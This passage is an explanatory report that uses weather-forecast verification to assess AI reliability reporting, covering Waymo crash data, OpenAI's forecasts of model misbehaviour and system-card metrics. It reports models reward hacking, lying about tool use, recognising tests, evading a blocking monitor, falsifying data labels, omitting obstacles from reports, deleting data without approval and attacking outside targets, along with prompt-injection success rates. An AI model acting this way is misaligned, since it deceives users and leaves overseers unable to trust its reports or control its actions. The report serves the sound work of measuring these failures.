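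The order makes it harder for Waymo to leave out bad results, but it doesn't require companies to report mileage, which is needed to calculate a crash rate. Waymo voluntarily publishes its mileage for each city and for areas of about half a square mile within each city. For each crash, it also lists the federal report number, which of Waymo's categories the crash belongs to, and the location, which NHTSA removes from the public version of the report. An outsider can therefore repeat the calculation or try a different benchmark.

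Waymo's release notes describe both corrections and changes of method. In October 2024 Waymo began counting crashes in which someone reported an injury of unknown severity, which added four earlier crashes to the total. It thanked two outsiders whose comments led to some of the October changes. In January 2025 it disclosed that a downloadable file had wrongly marked eight injury crashes as having no injuries, although the published rates were correct.

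### What other operators disclose

According to IIHS, Waymo is the only company that volunteers its driverless mileage, which implies that Tesla and Amazon's Zoox do not. IIHS identified 50 police-reportable crashes involving Cruise vehicles and 10 involving Zoox vehicles, but it couldn't calculate a rate for either company. Ten crashes could be a good or bad record, depending on the distance driven. Researchers could, however, calculate Cruise's rate in San Francisco because state regulators had collected its mileage.

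Jang compared the types of crashes that driverless and human-driven cars have rather than how often they crash, so the analysis didn't need mileage. Single-vehicle crashes and collisions in which one car turns across another's path each made up a smaller share of driverless crashes than of human ones. In the more serious rear-end crashes, the automated car was usually the one hit. These findings suggest which situations the cars handle well, but they don't show how often the cars crash, because a company could have the same mix of crashes at ten times the rate.

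Even the compulsory reports are hard to compare across companies. For a driverless car, Waymo enters "none" as the driver type, while Cruise entered a remote operator. Searching Jang's 2021–2024 sample for "none" returns 456 crashes, 455 of them Waymo's. Including remote operators adds 120 more, all from other companies.

The companies also write the descriptions of their own crashes, and the wording can mislead a reader. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the automated car had struck the other vehicle. When Jang used a language model to classify these crashes from their descriptions, it identified the automated car as the striking vehicle in only seven. Jang therefore used the recorded contact points for the main result.

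### What the crash rate leaves out

Waymo's comparison excludes freeways because its cars have driven too few miles on them. It also provides little evidence about conditions the cars have rarely driven in. Quartz (2026) reports analysts' objection that the cars use only urban roads mapped in advance, and Waymo notes that none of the cities in its data gets much snow.

On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways, calling its cars an "imminent hazard to public safety". *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) describes the two incidents behind the decision. Three Waymo cars entered a construction closure on Highway 101, and another tried to pass highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic on Highway 280. The department said that Waymo's cars had kept entering construction zones despite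 earlier corrective measures and restrictions.

Waymo replied that the Highway 101 incidents had caused no collisions or injuries, but it also paused freeway driving in its other markets. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that safety problems had now led the company to halt freeway rides in California twice in 2026.

The ban is consistent with the low crash rate. A car that drives through a closed work zone without crashing adds miles to Waymo's record, which very slightly lowers its crash rate. If such incidents are dangerous, some will eventually end in crashes, but a regulator can't reasonably wait until enough road workers have been hurt to produce a reliable statistic.

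Waymo could cover this kind of failure by publishing the percentage of road closures its cars encounter that they then enter. That figure would be hard to compare with human driving, because records seldom include people who stray into a work zone and leave without hitting anything.

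## OpenAI's forecasts of how often its models misbehave

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, has tried something close to weather forecasting. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), it estimated before release how often a new model would misbehave in each of 20 ways, then measured how often it did so with real users. The forecasts were usually right about the direction of large changes. But across all 20 categories, they were no more accurate than assuming that the new model would misbehave as often as the previous one.

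### Replaying old conversations

OpenAI's researchers take conversations that users had with the current model, pick user messages at random, and delete everything after each one. The new model then writes the next reply. Another AI model, the grader, checks each reply for a particular kind of misbehaviour, such as harassment or a false claim to have finished a task. The forecast is the share of replies that the grader flags.

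After the release, the researchers give the same grader a sample of production traffic, the real requests that users send to the model, together with its replies. Each part of the study has a counterpart in weather forecasting:

| Weather forecasting | OpenAI's study |
|---|---|
| Forecast | Share of replayed conversations in which the grader flags the new reply |
| Observation | Share of real replies that the grader flags after release |
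| Reference forecast | The previous model's rate in real use |
| Rules fixed in advance | Categories, dates and scoring formula, which the researchers registered publicly |

The reference forecast is like predicting that tomorrow's weather will be the same as today's. Williams and colleagues also compared the simulation with OpenAI's usual test, a set of hard prompts that made earlier models misbehave. Failure rates on these prompts are far higher than in real use, so the researchers converted them into forecasts of real rates by fitting a line for each category through the results of three earlier models.

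Replaying real conversations also reduces the risk that an AI model will recognise a test and behave better because of it. Meteorologists don't have this problem, because scoring a forecast doesn't affect the weather. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to tell tests from real use, it classed 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests, compared with 99–100% for conventional tests.

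### What the researchers registered

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4 Thinking, a model that reasons in writing before it answers, and about 200,000 were with each of three earlier models. Eleven of the 20 categories cover content that OpenAI prohibits or considers harmful. Most of the other nine cover deception, such as inventing search results.

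Only the GPT-5.4 forecasts were registered. The researchers produced those for earlier models afterwards, to see how the method would have done.

The researchers registered their first GPT-5.4 forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, although the measurement period had ended on 26 March. According to the paper, nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until 21 April. A weather service couldn't count a forecast issued after the day it covered, even if the forecaster didn't know what the weather had been. The researchers' precaution still has some value, but readers have to trust their account of it.

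After seeing the outcomes, the researchers corrected two errors. One had made the hard-prompt estimates too weak, and the other had put GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts at 74 per 100,000 replies instead of 267.7. Both corrections made the simulation look worse by comparison, so the researchers deserve credit for reporting them.

### The direction of change

For prohibited content, the researchers could compare the simulation with the hard prompts in 27 cases (nine categories in each of three releases). The real rate changed by at least 1.5-fold in 13 of these cases. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of the 13 (92%), and the hard prompts did so in seven (54%).

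Only four of the 13 cases come from GPT-5.4, so most of this result is retrospective. Three of the six failures of the hard prompts were in the extremism category, where every model had a perfect score on them, so they predicted no change. In the 14 cases with smaller changes, the simulation was right eight times and the hard prompts nine times.

### The size of the rates

The next table gives some of the GPT-5.4 results as rates per 100,000 replies. The last two columns show the factor by which each forecast was too high or too low.

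| Category | Forecast | Reference (GPT-5.2's rate) | Observed | Forecast off by | Reference off by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 198.2 | 65.0 | 206.8 | 1.04 | 3.2 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 15.9 | 25.0 | 15.9 | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| Hate | 25.1 | 17.9 | 39.0 | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| Harassment | 36.5 | 56.0 | 63.4 | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 127.2 | 267.7 | 322.3 | 2.5 | 1.2 |
| Calculator hacking | 1.7 | 11.0 | 35.2 | 21 | 3.2 |

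*Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), OpenAI's summary of the study, gives a median error factor of 1.5 for all the forecasts. If OpenAI forecasts 20 cases of some misbehaviour per 100,000 replies, and the model then writes 10 million replies, the forecast is 2,000 cases. Half of the forecasts were within a factor of 1.5, which in this example means a real number between about 1,330 and 3,000. The summary gives the largest errors as roughly tenfold, which would mean anything from 200 to 20,000 cases. The error for calculator hacking was twice as large.

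For the 20 GPT-5.4 categories, the simulation did about as well as the reference forecast, which was GPT-5.2's old rates. Both were off by a median factor of about 1.5. The simulation was within a factor of two in 15 categories and the reference in 13.

Williams and colleagues had registered the hypothesis that the simulation would beat this reference on a proper scoring rule, which penalises a forecast more the lower the probability it gave to the observed count. The simulation scored better in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse, so the results don't support the hypothesis. Its average score converts to a skill score of about −38%, with the observed rates as the perfect forecast.

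That figure depends heavily on a few categories. Without fabricated facts and calculator hacking, the skill would be about 60%. Excluding lying about tools as well lowers it to about −11%. The simulation can evidently detect some large changes that the reference misses, but one set of 20 forecasts is too small to establish how much skill it has.

The researchers emphasise the 11 categories whose rates changed by at least 1.5-fold. The simulation was closer than the reference forecast in eight of these, but in only three of the other nine. Large changes matter most, but choosing cases by their outcome risks the forecaster's dilemma. The reference forecast will do badly whenever rates change a lot, and the selection leaves out the simulation's false alarms, where it predicted a large change that didn't happen. For example, the simulation predicted that the rate of fabricated facts would fall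 to less than half of GPT-5.2's, but it rose by a fifth.

The paper also reports a correlation of 0.91 between forecast and observed rates on a logarithmic scale. Much of this correlation arises because some kinds of misbehaviour are always far more common than others. For GPT-5.4, the previous model's rates have nearly the same correlation with the observed rates as the forecasts do.

The simulation's estimates were more accurate than those from the hard prompts in six of nine categories. Its average score was also better, by a margin just large enough to pass the usual test for statistical significance. The researchers had corrected the hard-prompt estimates after seeing the outcomes, so they do not treat this result as confirmation.

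The researchers replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4 to find the source of the errors. A perfect simulation would have reproduced the real rates, so any difference beyond chance had to come from the simulation. Simulation error accounted for most of the largest forecast errors. Without it, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main cause was that their software generated replies differently from the software users get, and they say they have since fixed this. If they are right, later forecasts should be noticeably better.

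### Calculator hacking

GPT-5.1 introduced a kind of misbehaviour that OpenAI had not been tracking. The model used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. OpenAI classes this as reward hacking, in which a model earns credit in training without doing what its developers wanted.

The replay method includes an automated search for new kinds of misbehaviour. When the researchers ran the search on a simulation of GPT-5.1's release, it found calculator hacking, so they conclude that it would have revealed the problem before the actual release. A fixed list of tests could easily have missed calculator hacking, because nobody had thought to write a test for it.

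The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for the same behaviour, calculator hacking. The simulation predicted that it would almost disappear, but it became three times as common as with GPT-5.2. Finding a failure is therefore easier than predicting its rate. The researchers call the discovery limited evidence, since it involves a single, fairly common behaviour that they already knew about.

### How many conversations a rare failure needs

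If a failure occurs in a share $p$ of conversations, the chance of seeing it at least once in $N$ independent conversations is

$$1-(1-p)^N$$

If a model misbehaves in 0.003% of conversations, or 3 in 100,000, a sample of 100,000 conversations contains three cases on average. The chance that it contains at least one is 1 − 0.99997^100,000, or 95%. In general, if the true rate is $p$, a 95% chance of seeing at least one case requires about $3/p$ conversations.

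A single case shows that a failure exists but says little about how common it is. With 100 cases, chance typically moves the estimated rate by about 10%, but collecting that many takes far more conversations:

| True rate | Conversations for a 95% chance of one case | Conversations for about 100 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 100,000 |
| 3 in 100,000 | 100,000 | 3.3 million |
| 1 in 200,000 | 600,000 | 20 million |
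| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 1 billion |

Finley's tornadoes, which occurred on 1.8% of occasions, were 600 times as common as a failure with a rate of 0.003%.

OpenAI does not expect its method to measure anything rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. At that rate, a sample of 200,000 messages has a 37% chance of containing no cases. A catastrophic failure could be much rarer and still happen regularly in a service with hundreds of millions of users. The company therefore continues to use tests that provoke dangerous behaviour. These tests can show that a failure is possible but not how often it will happen.

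The researchers also searched the 700,000 real GPT-5.4 conversations for new kinds of misbehaviour and found none. They assumed the search would detect anything that appeared at least ten times. A failure that occurs in 0.0029% of conversations would appear about 20 times on average, with only a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. If the assumption holds, the result is good evidence against new failures that common, but hardly any evidence against rarer ones.

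### Agents and simulated tools

An AI agent may edit files, run programs or send requests to other computers as well as write replies, and a single task can involve hundreds of such actions. Replaying a task is difficult because the files and websites have changed since it was first run. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could also cause the damage that the researchers are trying to predict.

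Williams and colleagues had another AI model imitate the tools' responses. They used about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex, the company's coding agent. The imitating model had access to a record of the original task, a copy of the code from that time and a database of past responses. It also had read-only access to some network services.

OpenAI tested the realism of its simulations by showing a model a real and a simulated continuation of the same task and asking which was real. The model chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had little information to work from, and 49.5% of the time when it had all of it. Guessing would give 50%. When GPT-5.4 replayed its own tasks, its rates of misbehaviour were also close to the real ones. This result is more useful, because a simulation can look convincing and still give the wrong rate.

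OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) applies the method to a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol. (A system card is a developer's report on its tests of a model at release.) The simulation predicted that Sol would more often take actions that users would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without approval. OpenAI reports that it saw increases of similar size when it monitored employees' real use of the model. The forecast got the direction right, although the judge had become better at spotting the simulations and mistook them for real use only 42% of the time.

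### A test that outsiders can repeat

Outsiders can't replay OpenAI's private conversations, but they can use WildChat, a public set of about a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users agreed to publication in return for free access to older OpenAI models. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) replayed about 100,000 of these conversations with five OpenAI models and compared the rates of misbehavior with those in production traffic.

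The old WildChat conversations were surprisingly useful for forecasting. In the main paper's comparison of three of the models, forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent private conversations. The WildChat forecasts also correctly identified which of two models would misbehave less often in 64% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing. In Sheahan and Carroll's wider comparison, however, 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the actual rate, so errors could still be very large.

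The forecast errors were about 37 times as large in the six categories most closely connected with agents as in the others. Most WildChat conversations are short and involve no tools. Outsiders also usually can't see a model's written reasoning, which the grader uses to detect deception. In the main paper, hiding this reasoning from the grader raised the average error factor for those categories from 2.5 to 3.1.

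An outsider who repeats this test can check OpenAI's forecast but not the observation it is compared with, because only OpenAI can count what happens in ChatGPT. Bickel and Kim, by contrast, could compare The Weather Channel's forecasts with readings from public rain gauges.

### An AI model as the observer

A rain gauge measures rain independently of the forecast. OpenAI's observation instead comes from grading by GPT-5 Thinking, an earlier model in the same series as the models it grades. The same grader also produces the forecast, so many of its mistakes cancel out when the two are compared.

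Suppose a model fabricates facts in 40 of every 100,000 replies and the grader misses half of them. If the simulation is accurate, the forecast and the observation will both be 20 per 100,000. The forecast will look perfect, but the published rate will be half the true one. The best tracks for hurricanes have a similar weakness at short range, because they use some of the same measurements as the forecasts.

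False alarms are a particular problem when failures are rare. A grader that wrongly flags one harmless reply in 10,000 adds ten false cases per 100,000 replies, which is more than the observed rate in several of the 20 categories. OpenAI says in the GPT-5.6 card that its grader for fabricated facts is less precise than the others.

The remedy is to compare the grader's judgments with people's. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports such a check for a different grader, which monitors coding agents. Its probability of detection was 97.6% on 21 real cases that people had rated as serious and 69% on 63 borderline cases. These samples are small, and the check doesn't give a false alarm ratio for ordinary traffic. Williams and colleagues write that OpenAI had validated their study's graders for earlier system cards, but they don't give the graders' error rates.

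The grader may also become less accurate as the models change. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its written reasoning. If the measured rate of deception falls, the cause could be that a model deceives people less often or that the grader fails to detect deception more often.

A grader may also favour its own developer's models. Sheahan and Carroll used GPT-5.4 to judge 15 models from four companies and warned that it might be "marking its own homework". They got almost the same ranking with o3 as the judge, but o3 is also an OpenAI model, so the agreement does little to rule out a shared preference for OpenAI's models.

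### Who is missing from the record

The ChatGPT part of the study covers only users who let OpenAI use their conversations to improve its models. It leaves out temporary chats, business accounts, conversations with attached files and software that connects to the models directly. People who want to hide what they are doing may well prefer temporary chats, and businesses may use the models for quite different work. The forecasts and the observations both leave out this usage, so comparing them can't show whether misbehaviour is more or less common in it.

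OpenAI grades its own forecasts, as the National Hurricane Center does. But outsiders can recalculate the Center's scores from its public archive, while OpenAI publishes only overall rates because the conversations are private. OpenAI's researchers reported a failed hypothesis and a forecast that was off by a factor of 21, which is some reason to trust them but can't replace an outside check.

### Later system cards

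OpenAI has continued to make forecasts but has been slower to score them. In the GPT-5.5 card, from April 2026, it gave forecast rates and called the method experimental. In the July card for GPT-5.6, it gave new forecasts, including 8.6 violations of the harassment policy per 100,000 replies. It did not score the GPT-5.5 forecasts there because it had changed its simulation too much for a fair comparison. It promised to prioritize such checks in future cards.

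OpenAI had forecast about 56 harassment violations per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.5. The later card's simulations found no significant difference in harassment between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, so most of the 85% drop from 56 to 8.6 must come from a change in how OpenAI measured harassment. A reader who compared the two cards would attribute the whole drop to the new model.

The GPT-5.6 card includes a test of the simulation, in which GPT-5.5 replayed its own conversations. The median error factor was 1.2 for prohibited content and 1.5 for deception and similar behaviour. This test measures how realistic the simulation is but doesn't score a forecast, because OpenAI already knew the real rates.

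By July 2026, GPT-5.4 was still the only model for which OpenAI had registered forecasts and published their scores. The National Hurricane Center, by contrast, reports on its forecasts for every season.

OpenAI was still using the method in September, when it simulated more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks with GPT-6 Astra and found about half as many serious flags as for GPT-5.6 Sol. But the two earlier cards also gave forecast rates for ChatGPT in their sections on prohibited content, while that section of GPT-6 Astra's card has only results from hard prompts and other special tests.

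## What developers of language models publish about reliability

OpenAI's scored forecasts for GPT-5.4 are unusual. Developers mostly use system cards to publish information about how dependably their language models work. Many people want this information. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites an Anthropic study of more than 80,000 people, whose most common concern about AI was unreliability, including the work of checking for errors. The newest cards contain many measurements, some unflattering, but most come from deliberately hard cases, so users can't learn from them how often to expect a mistake.

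### Calibration since GPT-4

OpenAI's 2023 *GPT-4 Technical Report* includes a reliability diagram for the probabilities that the model assigned to its answers on multiple-choice exams. These probabilities differed from the observed frequency of correct answers by an average of 0.7 percentage points before OpenAI trained the model to be an assistant, and by 7.4 points afterwards.

Users rarely see those internal probabilities, but they can ask a model how sure it is. Wei and colleagues at OpenAI asked models to state their confidence in their answers to short factual questions in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024). The models were right more often when they stated higher confidence, but they overstated their confidence. The researchers also asked each question 100 times. The more often a model repeated an answer, the more likely that answer was to be right.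 For o1-preview, the best-calibrated model, the percentage of times it gave an answer was about equal to the percentage of such answers that were right.

Anthropic uses the word "calibration" more loosely. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the company's card for Claude Mythos Preview, treats calibration as one part of honesty and defines it as expressing appropriate uncertainty and not guessing when confidence is low. A model could do well by that definition by hedging in sensible places, without anyone checking whether answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time.

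The closest match to weather verification is a benchmark of questions about the future. In ForecastBench, which Karger and colleagues introduced in 2024, models give probabilities for events that haven't happened yet, so the answers can't be in the training data. The benchmark then calculates Brier scores, adjusted for the difficulty of the questions. In October 2025, the best model scored 0.101 and a group of expert human forecasters scored 0.081. Their skill scores were about 60% and 68% relative to a constant forecast of 50%, which is easy to beat. These figures predate the models released in 2026.

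### Tests that reward guessing

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) argues that ordinary benchmarks encourage overconfidence. Most give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 10% chance of being right therefore gains 0.1 points on average by guessing and nothing by saying "I don't know". If developers choose and train models to do well on such tests, they will end up with models that guess.

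Their remedy is to announce a confidence threshold $t$ in the question and to deduct $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. A model that has a probability $p$ of being right then expects

$$p-(1-p)\frac{t}{1-t}$$

points from answering, which is positive only if $p$ is greater than $t$. With a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer costs three points, so a model that is 60% sure would lose 0.6 points on average by answering.

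OpenAI illustrated the problem with two of its own models on the same short factual questions:

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

The older o4-mini had higher accuracy than the newer model but gave almost three times as many wrong answers. If each wrong answer lost one point, o4-mini would score −51 per 100 questions and the newer model −4.

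Kalai and colleagues argue that the most popular benchmarks should change their scoring, because another specialised hallucination test would have little effect while dozens of others reward guessing. They show that this incentive to guess exists, but not how many errors in everyday use come from it.

Artificial Analysis deducts points for wrong answers in its AA-Omniscience benchmark. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 came first on the benchmark's overall index but 15th on a component that measures how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of admitting that it doesn't know.

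A model can lead on a score that penalizes wrong answers and still be more likely to give a wrong answer when it doesn't have the right one. Suppose one model gets 60 of 100 questions right and 32 wrong, and declines 8. A more cautious model gets 40 right and 15 wrong, and declines 45. If each right answer earns a point and each wrong answer loses one, the first model leads by 28 to 25. But of the questions it didn't get right, it answered 80% wrongly and declined the rest, while the cautious model answered only 25% wrongly. A user who can't check the answers might reasonably prefer the cautious model.

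### Error rates in the system cards

OpenAI has published error rates for prompts chosen to resemble real ChatGPT use. Aigazine, a news site, gives these figures from the GPT-5.2 system card:

| Model | Wrong claims | Replies with a major error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking | 1.1% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 1.5% | 8.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.8% | 5.8% |

Fewer than one in a hundred of GPT-5.2's claims were wrong, but a reply contains many claims, and about one reply in 17 had a major error. The error rate per reply matters more to most users than the rate per claim.

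The choice of baseline affects how much progress these figures show. GPT-5.2 made major errors in 34% fewer replies than GPT-5.1, but in only 21% fewer than GPT-5. Part of the improvement over GPT-5.1 therefore reversed an increase in errors between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1. Comparing each new model only with the previous one is like using last season's storms as the reference forecast for this season's.

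The factuality test in the GPT-6 Astra system card (September 2026) uses ChatGPT conversations in which users of earlier models had reported a factual error. OpenAI gives the share of replies that contain any error and the share that repeat the error the user reported, and warns readers not to take either as an error rate in production traffic. Neither figure takes the model's confidence into account. The same test appears in *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (7 October 2026) and *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (26 October 2026), so the results could become a longer series.

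Tests built from old failures also tend to favour new models. Suppose two models each give wrong answers on 10% of topics, but on different topics. A test made up of the first model's failures will make the second look far better, even though the two are equally good. OpenAI acknowledges a version of this problem for its fixed set of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's refusals). It says it expects the older models to score lower because it designed the prompts to defeat them.

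Developers also change their tests. In one test, a second AI model blocks an action, and researchers count how often the first model tries to get round the block. In the original card, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 5% of runs. OpenAI then updated the test, and an appendix added on 22 September, less than three weeks after the card, gives 7.3% for the same model. A reader who didn't know about the update could wrongly conclude that the model had got worse.

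When OpenAI changes a test, it reruns older models on the new version and warns that scores from earlier system cards are generally not comparable with the latest ones. This allows a fair comparison between two or three models at one time, but readers can't combine the cards into a long record like the National Hurricane Center's database of individual errors.

The Astra card has a dated list of changes, including a correction to its health scores after OpenAI found that it had set up the tests wrongly.

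The card's best comparison with a fixed baseline comes from the simulated coding tasks, on which Astra received about half as many serious flags as GPT-5.6 Sol. The rate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 0.135%, and it was nearly the same, 0.131%, when OpenAI later reran that model on 50,319 tasks alongside GPT-6 Sol. Milder flags also fell, from 19.5% of tasks for GPT-5.6 Sol to 13.6% for Astra, although Astra received more flags for searching for credentials.

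In 9.6% of the tasks, Astra's written reasoning showed signs that it had detected it was being tested, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI excluded those tasks, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags, so test detection that appears in the written reasoning doesn't explain the improvement. OpenAI cautions that outside use differs from its employees' tasks.

Newer models don't improve on every measure, and OpenAI reports some of the declines. It published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* on 17 November 2026. According to Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), the card reports that both new models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when describing their work. This could matter more than a small change in accuracy to someone who delegates a task and reads only the summary.

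### Which product was tested

A model can behave quite differently depending on its instructions and safeguards. The Astra card reports OpenAI's tests of its models on office tasks with and without a policy on when to ask the user for approval. Users get the policy by default.

| Share of tasks with a harmful outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Any kind, without the policy | 18.8% | 3.4% |
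| Any kind, with the policy | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transactions, without the policy | 38.0% | 6.8% |
| Unauthorised transactions, with the policy | 7.4% | 4.3% |

GPT-5.6 Sol's overall rate was more than five times Astra's without the policy and less than three times with it. OpenAI designed the tasks to elicit problems, so none of these rates applies to ordinary use, but the lower ratio is the better guide for someone choosing between the two products.

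Developers also choose how long a model may reason during a test. In an August 2026 update to GPT-5.6, OpenAI ran its safety tests at the lowest reasoning setting because that setting reflects the vast majority of usage. It ran its capability tests at the highest setting to find the upper limit. Both choices make sense, but the two sets of results together don't describe the model at any single setting.

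Products with different names may use the same model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a single model that the company sells in two forms with different safeguards.

The instructions supplied to a model also affect its honesty. On coding tasks chosen to elicit dishonesty, GPT-5.6 Sol misrepresented its work about four times as often as Astra at the highest reasoning setting. OpenAI ran this test without the standard instructions its products include against such behaviour. The result may therefore apply better to programmers who connect their own software to the models than to people who use ChatGPT.

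Testers could make such results easier to interpret by recording the interface, settings and date with every answer, much as a weather office records when it issued a forecast.

### Doing the same task twice

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same request can succeed once and fail the next time. An average success rate doesn't show how often this happens. An agent that completes 80% of tasks might always fail on the same fifth of them, in which case users can learn which tasks to avoid, or it might fail at random on one attempt in five at every task.

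Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models on two benchmarks and calculated 12 measures in four groups:

| Group | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, follow similar steps and cost about the same |
| Robustness | How much accuracy survives faulty tools, a rearranged environment or reworded instructions |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's stated confidence matches its success rate and separates successes from failures |
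| Safety | How often the agent breaks rules, and how serious the harm is |

In one study, reliability improved only slightly over 24 months of model releases, while accuracy rose much more. The leading developers' models had similar scores.

Their measure of consistent outcomes is the average of $(2\hat p-1)^2$ across tasks, where $\hat p$ is the agent's success rate on a task over several runs. An agent that always succeeds or always fails at a task scores 1, one that succeeds half the time scores 0, and one that succeeds nine times in ten scores 0.64. The researchers deliberately gave consistent failure the top score to separate consistency from ability, so the score is useful only alongside the success rate.

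The score also depends on the number of runs per task. With five runs, an agent that succeeds at random half the time would score about 0.2 on average, because five runs can't split evenly and will sometimes all succeed or all fail.

The predictability score depends more on ability than the paper suggests, because it is one minus the Brier score, which varies with the base rate of success. Suppose one agent succeeds on half its tasks and always states 50% confidence, while another succeeds on 95% and always states 95%. Both are perfectly calibrated, but their stated confidence doesn't distinguish the tasks they will fail from the others. The first scores 0.75 and the second about 0.95. A skill score that used each agent's own success rate as the reference forecast would give both zero.

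Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall score, which averages the other three groups, and prefer to treat it as a separate limit. They reason that an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% would look excellent in an average.

A high average can also hide how often a model will fail in repeated use. If a model is right 95% of the time and its errors are random, it would answer the same question correctly ten times in a row for only about 60% of questions. If it instead always failed on the same 5% of questions, it would answer the other 95% correctly all ten times.

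System cards report results over repeated attempts when an attacker could keep trying. One test in the Astra card covers prompt injection, in which an attacker hides malicious instructions in material that an agent reads. Over 15 attempts per scenario, the estimated chance of at least one successful attack was 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In a separate internal test, 99.79% of individual attacks on Astra failed. At that rate, an attacker who made 100 independent attempts would have a 19% chance of succeeding at least once.

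Repeated testing also reveals rare failures that don't involve attackers. Apollo Research ran Astra 10,000 times on a simulated research task, and the model falsified data labels in 17 runs. A tester who stopped at 100 runs would have had only about a 16% chance of seeing a falsification. GPT-5.6 Sol falsified labels in 36 of 100 runs. Apollo warns, however, that Astra's reasoning often identified the task as a test, so its low rate is weak evidence about real use.

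Small changes in the wording of instructions can matter as much as repetition. The UK's AI Security Institute gave Astra simulated hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled out using it more explicitly. A card that gave only one of these figures would mislead anyone whose instructions were closer to the other version.

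### What the law requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish a safety framework and to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. Developers must also publish a report with each new model, and the largest developers must include a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk. The law reserves that term for dangers such as the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, which excludes ordinary factual errors, even those that reach many people.

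New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 both take effect on 1 January 2027. The RAISE Act will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, SB 315 is the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

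The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Those that sign its safety chapter agree to assess severe risks, monitor their models after release and report serious incidents. Much of the resulting information goes to regulators rather than the public.

None of these duties requires a developer to publish regularly updated figures on how often its model is wrong in ordinary use. The incident reports won't provide an error rate either, because they don't include how much people used the system.

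The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as some used in hiring or education, to state their systems' level of accuracy in the instructions for use. This is a single declared figure, like a specification on a product label, and providers don't have to publish regular comparisons of it with the systems' later performance.

Voluntary disclosure has also fallen, by at least one measure. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues scored AI companies out of 100 on how much they disclose about their main models. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Some of the fall may be due to new indicators and the inclusion of several companies for the first time.

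Companies disclosed least about their training data, their computing power, and how people use their models and with what effects. The last is the most relevant to reliability, because nobody outside the company can calculate a failure rate from a list of failures without knowing how much people use the model and for what.

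## Weather-service practices that could carry over to AI systems

AI developers could adopt most of the weather services' practices on their own, because they have the requests, the replies and software to grade the replies. Comparisons between companies, shared rules and a public archive would need an outside body. Face recognition already has such a body, which publishes error rates for hundreds of programs. A few features of weather verification don't transfer, partly because people react to an AI system's output, whereas a forecast doesn't change the weather.

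### What a developer could do alone

An AI developer would publish a written rule for what counts as a wrong answer before it sampled any answers, just as a weather service defines rain in advance. OpenAI did something similar when it registered its 20 categories of misbehaviour. Many answers are harder to judge because they have no clear truth. Two people can agree that a date is wrong but disagree about whether the advice in a reply is wrong. The developer could calculate the error rate only from answers that graders can check, and publish the number they couldn't judge.

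Even when answers can be checked, the answer key has to be correct. Rabanser and colleagues tested agents on a simulated airline help desk, after other researchers had found mistakes in 24 of its 50 tasks. The agents looked noticeably better calibrated when those tasks were excluded, because an agent that was rightly sure of its answer had seemed overconfident when the key was wrong.

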